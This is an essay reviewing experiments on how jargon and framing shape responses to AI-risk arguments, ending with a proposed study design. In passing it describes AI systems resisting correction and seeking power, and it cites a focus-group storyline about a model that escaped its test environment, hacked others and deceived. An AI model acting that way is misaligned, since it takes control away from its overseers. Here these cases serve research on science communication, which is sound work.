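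Human-like words also differ from jargon in that everyone knows them. A reader has no trouble with "how they think", so the edit probably didn't make the articles much easier or harder to read. Hou and colleagues didn't measure how easy the text felt or whether readers trusted the authors. They also paid participants $16.50 to read the whole packet, and excluded 85 of the 900 for answering fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly. An experiment designed this way leaves out most of the people who would give up on a difficult text or not understand it. The result is a good reason to doubt that small changes of tone alter opinions about AI, but it is much weaker evidence about jargon such as "mesa-optimizer".

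### Which dangers people find compelling

Campaigners have mostly tested the content of their messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

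Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that took part, says in its summary of the paper, also called *From catastrophic to concrete*, that this was so "across all demographics". But in the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

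The ranking also depends on how well the researchers wrote the three one-sentence messages for each theme. They kept the messages similar in length, but one bad message lowered the average for mental health. People disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero, which means that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Perhaps a better message about extinction would have scored higher too. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the approach within each theme, using for example a warning, an appeal to consensus or a story, and found that the theme mattered more than the approach. That agrees with what Hou and colleagues found, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test jargon.

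Because people had to choose between messages, the method shows which ones they found more compelling, but not whether a message about extinction would do any good by itself. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Someone can share that concern and still find a message about their job more likely to make them write to their representative, which is reasonable if they expect to lose their job first.

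The researchers offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things that have no connection to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. The first fits their results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but did better than those about existential risk, and focus group participants talking about children kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The third fits better, since almost everyone knows someone who has a job or a child.

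The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations produced the paper, and they want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously and argue that pressure over everyday harms could lead to rules, such as safety tests before release, that also guard against catastrophe. So they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, though the result suits the strategy they recommend.

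More recent focus groups suggest that the order in which a message presents risks may matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of groups in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message from moment to moment as they listen. According to Engagious, one storyline in favour of safety rules worked with both sexes and both political camps. It begins with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moves to emerging problems, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, before turning to future catastrophes.

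These focus groups also tested content, but they were too small to reliably estimate how the public would respond, and agreeing with a storyline in a session is easier than acting on it later. Still, the result helps explain how catastrophe could rank last in the 2025 survey and have a place in an effective message. The survey presented each sentence about extinction on its own, next to sentences about jobs, while the storyline brings up catastrophe after describing an event that has already happened. Writers had fewer such events to point to when Trippenbach and colleagues did their fieldwork.

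Noah Wilson, an advocate who wants a mass movement for AI safety, tested a text with real rationalist vocabulary in a small experiment. Each of 100 Americans read one of four short texts and said how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulation. One text reported experts' worries, one compared superintelligent AI with something more familiar, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. The fourth explained "convergent instrumental goals", the idea behind instrumental convergence. It defined the term, used money as an example of something that helps with almost any goal, and described an AI system that seeks more computing power to design a nuclear power plant.

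Across all four texts, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned. The text on instrumental goals had the smallest average effect on concern (1.24 on Wilson's scale), and the story of gradual loss of control had the largest (1.88). These two texts also ranked lowest and highest for support for regulation, at 1.60 and 2.04. This pattern fits the idea that abstract terms weaken an argument even when the writer defines them.

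However, the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = .179 for concern), so they could easily be due to chance. Only 25 people read each text, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. He would have needed more than 200 people to have a good chance of detecting differences of the size he saw. The texts also differed in content, and a story may move people more than an explanation does, regardless of vocabulary. Nobody read an unrelated text, so it isn't clear how many people would have reported more concern simply because Wilson asked them about it.

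Wilson's own conversations had suggested otherwise. He had found a brief explanation of instrumental goals effective with people who said that a machine has no desires. Both could be true, because in a conversation people can say what puzzles them, and a friend can choose an explanation that fits the objection.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who helped give "corrigible" its technical meaning, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Trippenbach and colleagues had singled out the book's message as one that most people would probably dismiss because it confronts them with death. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and 13 minutes of questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and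 After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience responded.

Before and after, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody does much to hold the companies back. They picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

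| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The gain of 12 points comes from nine people, who moved up by about 20 points on average, or roughly one range on the scale. The other six gave the same answer as before. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

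There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change the argument caused. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the average change would be too high. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. Most importantly, everyone had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and the typical attendee already put the risk at around 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. So the event doesn't show how the general public would react, and it is weak evidence against the prediction by Trippenbach and colleagues.

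It does show that people who are curious enough to come, but know little about the subject, can follow the argument well enough to be moved by it. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for all participants. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. The easiness effect suggests another explanation, that a clear account from a skilled speaker can leave newcomers surer of their judgement than an hour on the subject justifies.

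Everyone in Kestin and Soares's study heard the same talk, so it tested neither wording nor content. But one of their questions, which other audiences were also asked, came from a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed in 2023. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that year, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. At the talk, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. The gap between audiences is far larger than any effect of wording in these studies, although the surveys were up to three years apart. The poll also shows that many people will agree with a sentence about extinction, even if they find one about jobs more compelling.

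### AI researchers and the vocabulary of AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Most were academics who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. The table gives the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

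| Concept | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (keeping control of AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |

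Field classed each term as widely known, specific to its field or highly specialised. He classed instrumental convergence as specific to its field, along with empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning. Among academics, 70% hardly knew instrumental convergence and 26% hardly knew empirical risk minimization. Only 21% of all the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it. Others had heard of it or knew a little.) Familiarity with the term across the field is probably lower, because about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply. If most AI academics don't know the term, a newspaper reader almost certainly doesn't.

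Many of them accepted a similar idea anyway. When Field asked whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, 51% agreed. Instrumental convergence is a slightly different claim, that such behaviour would follow from having almost any goal. Still, the result suggests that researchers can consider the substance of an argument without knowing its name, and that a writer who uses only the name would needlessly lose many of them.

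Field also found that experts who knew the terms were more worried. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks (r = −.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinions. A good part of it may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary and are by far the most concerned.

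If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle to concern about AI risk, reading them should have made the experts more concerned. Field randomly assigned the experts one of four passages. Three argued that advanced technology or AI is dangerous: a sober excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only large differences.

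The passages varied in author, argument and style all at once. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, perhaps because he wrote a leading AI textbook. The expert objections that Field quotes are about reasoning and evidence, not vocabulary. Plainer words wouldn't have answered the expert who wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", or the one who said that nobody with a scientific brain would extrapolate from a trend in that way.

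According to Field, Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022, found that machine-learning researchers preferred texts written for them, which tended to be by other machine-learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. Only 28 researchers rated the texts, which differed in content and author as well as style, so the researchers may have preferred the ones that made milder claims. The preference also isn't evidence that they enjoy jargon as such, because machine-learning terms are easy reading for people who use them every day, whereas "instrumental convergence" is as unfamiliar to most of these researchers as it is to anyone else.

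## What the findings predict for an AI-risk argument in rationalist vocabulary

Although the experiments mostly covered other subjects, they allow some predictions about how lay readers would react to an AI catastrophe argument in rationalist vocabulary. A concrete sentence makes it easier to see which findings apply. The one below, also invented, packs the same eight terms as the earlier example into fewer words, and it is denser than most real writing about AI risk:

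> By default, instrumental convergence makes a mesa-optimizer with misaligned terminal goals incorrigible, and with short timelines and a hard takeoff my p(doom) is high.

Three of the eight terms are two words long, so 11 of the 24 words, or 46%, belong to a special term.

### How much jargon a reader can take

*Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public and science communication* (Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues, 2017) describes the De-Jargonizer, a website that marks words general readers are unlikely to know. It classifies words by how often they appeared in about 250,000 BBC articles from 2012 to 2015, which contain more than 90 million words. A word with over 1,000 appearances counts as common, one with 50 to 1,000 as mid-frequency, and anything rarer, or less than once in 1.8 million words, as jargon. The website scores each text by subtracting from 100 the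 percentage of jargon words and half the percentage of mid-frequency words.

Rakedzon and colleagues recommend that jargon make up at most 2% of a text for the public. This is the 98% standard mentioned earlier, which they trace to a 2000 study by Hu and Nation. A later study of adults reading in a second language set the minimum at 95% familiar words. A 24-word sentence can contain no unknown words under the 98% standard and one under the 95% standard.

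Scientists use too much jargon even when they try to write simply. Rakedzon and colleagues ran the De-Jargonizer on 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two journals. Jargon made up 17% of the words in the genetics journal's abstracts and 12% in its lay summaries. In the computational biology journal, the figures were 10% and 8%.

The De-Jargonizer would probably rate the invented sentence as far too technical and still miss most of its jargon, because it checks one word at a time. "Hard" and "goals" must be common in BBC articles, the second partly because of football, so the tool would probably not flag them. Rakedzon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with the example of "fatigue", which the tool rated as a mid-frequency word in a text that used it in its engineering sense. The tool also splits words at hyphens, so "mesa-optimizer" becomes two words. If it marked "mesa",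 "optimizer", "misaligned" and "incorrigible", it would count four jargon words in 25, or 16%, about a third of the real share.

"Terminal goals", "short timelines" and "hard takeoff" are hidden jargon. A reader might take "short timelines" to mean tight project deadlines and not notice the mistake. In WAMC's article, Lombrozo says that hidden jargon leaves the expert thinking she has been clear and the reader thinking he has understood.

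Some words may mislead readers without the reader or the writer noticing. Lombrozo calls these double-masked jargon, and "goal" is a good candidate. AI researchers often say that a system has a goal when they mean only that its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome. A lay reader may take this to mean that the machine wants something, and dismiss the argument because machines don't want anything, as some of the people Wilson talked to did. "By default" is another candidate. In writing about AI risk it means "unless somebody takes steps to prevent it", but most people know it from software settings.

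### Three other versions

A writer could keep the sentence and put a definition beside each term:

> By default, instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as money) makes a mesa-optimizer (a trained system that searches for its own ways to reach a goal) incorrigible (inclined to resist correction) if its terminal goals (goals it pursues for their own sake) are misaligned (unintended). With short timelines (little time until AI matches people) and a hard takeoff (a leap from there to far greater ability within days) as well, my p(doom) (estimated probability of catastrophe) is high.

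The definitions lengthen the sentence from 24 words to 84, and a careful writer would split it up. Dropping the terms and stating each step of the argument takes 121 words:

> Companies may soon build AI systems that are as capable as people and make their own plans. Developers train such systems instead of writing out their aims, so a system could end up with aims that nobody intended. Whatever its aims were, it would have a better chance of achieving them with more money and computing power, and almost no chance if somebody switched it off or changed its aims. The system would therefore try to stop people from correcting it, unless developers found a way to prevent that. It might also go from matching people's abilities to far exceeding them within days, leaving little time to fix the mistake. I think there is a high chance this ends in catastrophe.

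A writer in a hurry might use plain words and leave the steps out:

> Unless someone prevents it, advanced AI will have the wrong aims and resist correction. It may arrive soon and improve very fast, so there is a high chance of catastrophe.

This short version gives no reasons. For a reader who doesn't know the terms, the original gives none either.

The table shows what the experiments predict for lay readers. A prediction is firm if the evidence is strong and the effect hardly depends on the subject of the text, fair if the evidence is good but comes from very different texts, and weak if it depends on mixed or indirect results.

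| Version | Ease | Trust in the writer | Satisfaction | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Harder than either plain version (firm) | Less honest and well-meaning (fair); perhaps more expert (weak) | Above the short plain version, below the full one (fair) | Slightly below the full plain version (weak) |
| Jargon with definitions | Between the jargon and full plain versions (weak) | No clear prediction | Near the full plain version, if the definitions supply reasons (weak) | No clear prediction |
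| Plain, with the steps | Easy (firm) | Slightly more honest and well-meaning than with jargon (fair) | Highest (fair) | Slightly higher than with jargon (weak) |
| Plain, without the steps | Easy to read (firm), but no easier to understand than the full version (fair) | No clear prediction | Lowest (fair) | No clear prediction |

The predictions about ease are the safest. In the Ohio State experiment, ten terms in three sentences made a text feel about 0.7 standard deviations harder, and the invented sentence has eight terms in one. It is less certain that definitions would make the sentence feel easier. Pop-up definitions had no detectable effect on felt ease at Ohio State, but Shulman has since said that people didn't use them, and a definition in brackets is hard to miss. In the climate-term experiment, plainer wording that mostly explained terms on the spot improved both understanding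 and ease, but those readers didn't face eight interruptions in one sentence. The defined version should at least produce better quiz scores than the bare jargon.

Three experiments on trust found that technical wording makes a writer seem less honest, or that plain wording makes a writer seem more honest, so plain versions of the AI-risk argument should seem more honest. In the forum experiment, technical wording also made writers seem more expert, but that effect is less likely to carry over to rationalist vocabulary, because "mesa-optimizer" lacks the prestige of medical terms and "p(doom)" may sound like a joke to someone who hasn't heard it before.

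The predictions about satisfaction come from Cruz and Lombrozo. An outsider who reads that instrumental convergence makes a system incorrigible is much like someone who reads that candy sparks because charged leptons collide. If the experiments' results for circular and complete explanations held for AI, readers would rate the jargon sentence 0.4 points more satisfying than the short plain version and 1.2 points less satisfying than the full plain version, on a seven-point scale. But participants in those experiments could accept that the candy sparks and had only to judge the explanation. A reader of the AI argument also has to decide whether the catastrophe is likely.

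Belief is the hardest outcome to predict. Jargon's effect in the Ohio State study shrank to less than 0.1 standard deviations when the outcome was support for the technologies. The easiness effect suggests that plain wording is more persuasive, but one of the largest tests, by Fick and colleagues, didn't find it. A claim without reasons may also win agreement, since 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll agreed with a one-sentence statement about extinction that gave none.

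Readers of the jargon version may be more inclined to ask an expert before making up their minds, as Cruz and Lombrozo's readers were. With AI risk, the answer would depend heavily on whom they asked. Field cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

### Fear of AI and trust in the warning

Jargon might make AI seem more dangerous, as hard-to-pronounce names did for food additives in Song and Schwarz's study, while making the person warning about it less believable. A reader could then conclude from the invented sentence that AI is sinister and the writer is a crank, and might worry more but still ignore the writer's recommendations.

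However, the studies of warnings suggest that the conflict may be mild. Bullock and colleagues found a small rise in perceived risk, but their texts favoured the technologies, and resisting a warning should lower perceived risk. In Shulman and Bullock's experiment, jargon on average slightly raised both perceived risk to society and credibility. If AI warnings worked the same way, jargon would help the writer slightly on both measures, though these increases may not replicate.

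The effect probably also varies by term. In the back-pain experiment, a technical name made the pain seem worse only if it suggested something bad. "Doom" does, and so does "incorrigible", which suggests a hopeless criminal. But "misaligned", "convergence" and "timelines" sound merely technical or administrative. Much of the rationalist vocabulary is therefore hard to understand without being frightening, which makes it poorly suited to a warning.

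### What the jargon may hide

The invented sentence contains the claim that a system with misaligned goals would resist correction, but no reason to think that anyone will build such a system. Without that reason, it doesn't follow that catastrophe is likely. The full plain version has to supply it, and a reader who sees that a system "could end up with aims that nobody intended" would naturally ask how likely that is.

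It also doesn't follow that a system would try to gain power just because power would help it achieve its aims. A system that wanted only to translate a document by noon might gain little from resisting people, and might fail if it tried. People who believe the argument have replies to this objection, but an outsider couldn't tell from the jargon sentence that the objection exists.

Defining all eight terms doesn't necessarily close such gaps in the argument. The second version's definition of instrumental convergence explains what the term means, but not why such a tendency should exist.

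The effect of plain wording should therefore depend on whether the argument is complete. If steps are missing, removing the jargon should make the argument less satisfying, because readers will notice gaps that the jargon seemed to fill. If every step is there, removing the jargon should make the argument easier to understand and perhaps a little more satisfying. A campaigner who tested plain wording only on an incomplete argument might conclude that jargon works. But that advantage depends on readers assuming that a technical term stands for a good reason, and it shrank by about two fifths when Cruz and Lombrozo had people try to answer one follow-up question.

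Writers may make the same assumption about their own terms. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants judged their explanations somewhat better after writing them out. They were laypeople, and nobody has tested whether the exercise helps someone who has used "instrumental convergence" for years. Still, writing the argument without its special terms is an easy way to check that there is a reason behind each one.

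### Readers who are specialists

Regular readers of LessWrong know all eight terms and would probably find the jargon version quick and clear. Machine-learning researchers are a different audience, although outsiders might group the two together. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", so most of them would find the sentence nearly as opaque as the public would.

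Researchers may also object to the kind of argument. Field quotes the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophy approach, which considers very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments about them. The invented sentence takes the philosophy approach. Gates and Burns's *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), the small study of reading preferences mentioned earlier, is consistent with researchers objecting to that approach. Steinhardt's blog posts came first, while essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which effective altruists tend to admire, came near the bottom. In their comments, researchers asked for empirical evidence and objected to speculation.

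But one commenter on the post pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and never claims that AI threatens human existence, so his posts are easier to agree with. Another suspected that the authors' standing mattered and suggested showing researchers the same texts under different names.

Plain wording would also help specialists see what they disagree with. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing methods can produce it. Many of these people would reject the first two sentences of the full plain version. That would disappoint a writer who wants their agreement, but it would let them argue about the specific step they think is wrong instead of giving up at "mesa-optimizer".

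### Reasons to keep some terms

Jargon exists because it is useful to the people who share it. *Spotting Jargon* (2025), from COMPASS, an organisation that trains scientists to communicate, praises its precision and efficiency within a discipline. Shulman agrees that it suits scientific audiences, according to Ohio State University, and according to Physics Today it can make professionals more credible and persuasive to one another. The full plain version is five times as long as the jargon one, so two people who discuss AI risk every day would waste a lot of time using it.

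But the terms are less precise than they look. People differ on whether the "doom" in p(doom) means extinction or any permanent loss of control, and on whether to assume that companies carry on unhindered, so two people with the same p(doom) may have answered different questions. "High" is also vague, and readers of the invented sentence or any of its plain versions have to guess the number. The climate-report experiments suggest that a writer should give the number, as in "about a one-in-three chance that AI wipes out humanity or takes control from it for good this century".

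A term also gives readers something to search for. Searching for "instrumental convergence" can lead them to Bostrom's paper and its critics, while searching for the plain explanation doesn't lead to any particular source. Searching for "takeoff" or "timelines" alone mostly turns up other subjects. A term is of little use for searching unless other people use it. Baram-Tsabari, Wolfson and Segev, in *Jargon in science communication research and practice*, ran the De-Jargonizer on papers from their own field's journal and separated the rare words that several papers shared from those that appeared in only one. They also cite a study of millions of scientific titles and abstracts, in which 79% of the acronyms appeared fewer than ten times.

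*Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* gives a more social reason for keeping terms, which is that carefully chosen jargon can bring readers into the "club" of people who use it. It also recommends definitions and context that suit the audience. A newcomer may feel admitted after learning one new term but is more likely to feel excluded by eight in a sentence, as the Ohio State results on people's identification with science suggest.

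A writer addressing the public could therefore keep one or two terms and drop the rest. "Instrumental convergence" is a good one to keep, since it names the central idea and readers will see it again. Explaining the idea before naming it should help: "Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and without being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence." However, none of the experiments on definitions compared this order with putting the term first.

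### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign participants to read an argument for AI catastrophe with jargon, with jargon and definitions beside it, or in plain words. All three versions must contain the same steps in the same order. The invented sentence leaves out reasons that the full plain version gives, so the jargon version would need extra sentences, such as "Resource acquisition and shutdown avoidance are instrumentally useful for almost any terminal goal."

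Researchers should test several sets of texts, because the quirks of a single set could produce the result. Shulman and Bullock say this about their own experiment and recommend several messages. They raised the payment from $0.80 to $2.00 halfway through to recruit people faster. The better-paid participants, who took part up to a week later, found the texts about 0.67 points harder to read. That difference is almost as large as the one jargon made to the emergency policy message. Researchers should therefore pay everyone the same and assign people to all the versions throughout the study.

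Four outcomes matter most:

- A quiz would test understanding. Its questions should use plain words for everyone, or it would only test vocabulary. "Why might a system built to translate documents try to avoid being switched off?" would do, with two people marking the answers without knowing which version each participant had read.
- Separate questions would measure trust in the writer's expertise, honesty and good will.
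- Participants would estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.
- At the end, participants could either read a second page or finish for the same pay. This would show what people do, whereas *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* relied on their own reports of interest.

Any attention check should come before the argument, because excluding people who got lost in the text would remove the readers whom jargon had hurt most. For the same reason, the researchers should count those who quit halfway.

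The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. By the usual standards, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Meeting both standards requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus a margin of 0.84). For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference, in standard deviations, is √(2/n). For an effect size (d) of 0.2, setting 0.2 equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 392. The experiment needs about 390 people in each of its three groups, or nearly 1,200 in all.

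Showing that definitions cancel the harm done by jargon takes more people. Readers might prefer the defined version because it contains more explanation, which could help a plain text too. To rule this out, researchers would need a fourth group that reads the plain version with explanatory notes of the same length. They would then test whether the gap between jargon and plain wording is smaller with notes than without. This comparison involves four averages, so the standard error rises to √(4/n). The same calculation then gives 4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 784, or about 785 people per group and more than 3,100 in total.

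| Size of jargon's effect, in standard deviations | People per group to detect it | People per cell to show that definitions cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (felt ease at Ohio State) | 33 | 66 |
| 0.3 (honesty and good will in the forum experiment) | 174 | 348 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| 0.1 (about the indirect effect on perceived risk at Ohio State) | 1,568 | 3,136 |

Studying felt ease thus takes fewer participants than studying belief, which may be one reason there is so much more evidence about ease. The Ohio State experiment had about 160 people per cell, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect if definitions cancelled 0.44 standard deviations or more of the loss of ease. It would probably have detected a full recovery, but it could easily have missed a recovery of half. With four main outcomes, researchers might also adopt a stricter significance threshold of 1.25% for each,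 which raises the number of people needed per group from about 390 to about 560. Samples of this size are feasible, since Rethink Priorities had about 700 people in each of its three groups.

The combination of results would matter more than any one of them. If readers of the defined version did as well on the quiz as plain-text readers but trusted the writer less, that would support Bullock and colleagues' view that the feeling of difficulty does harm even when people understand the words. If the two groups matched on every outcome, writers could keep their terms as long as they explained them. If jargon raised readers' estimates of the danger but lowered their quiz scores, they would be more afraid of a risk they understood less well.

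The researchers could also give other participants an incomplete argument, with or without jargon, to test whether jargon hides missing steps. In Cruz and Lombrozo's second set of experiments, the gain from jargon was about 0.8 points larger for circular explanations than for complete ones, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction that large would take only about 200 people per cell.

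Specialists would be much harder to recruit. Field emailed 1,090 people to get 111 replies, and at that rate, recruiting three groups of 392 machine-learning researchers would take more than 11,000 invitations. Having each researcher read several short arguments, each in a different wording, would require far fewer people, but they could then compare the wordings, which readers of a single blog post can't do.
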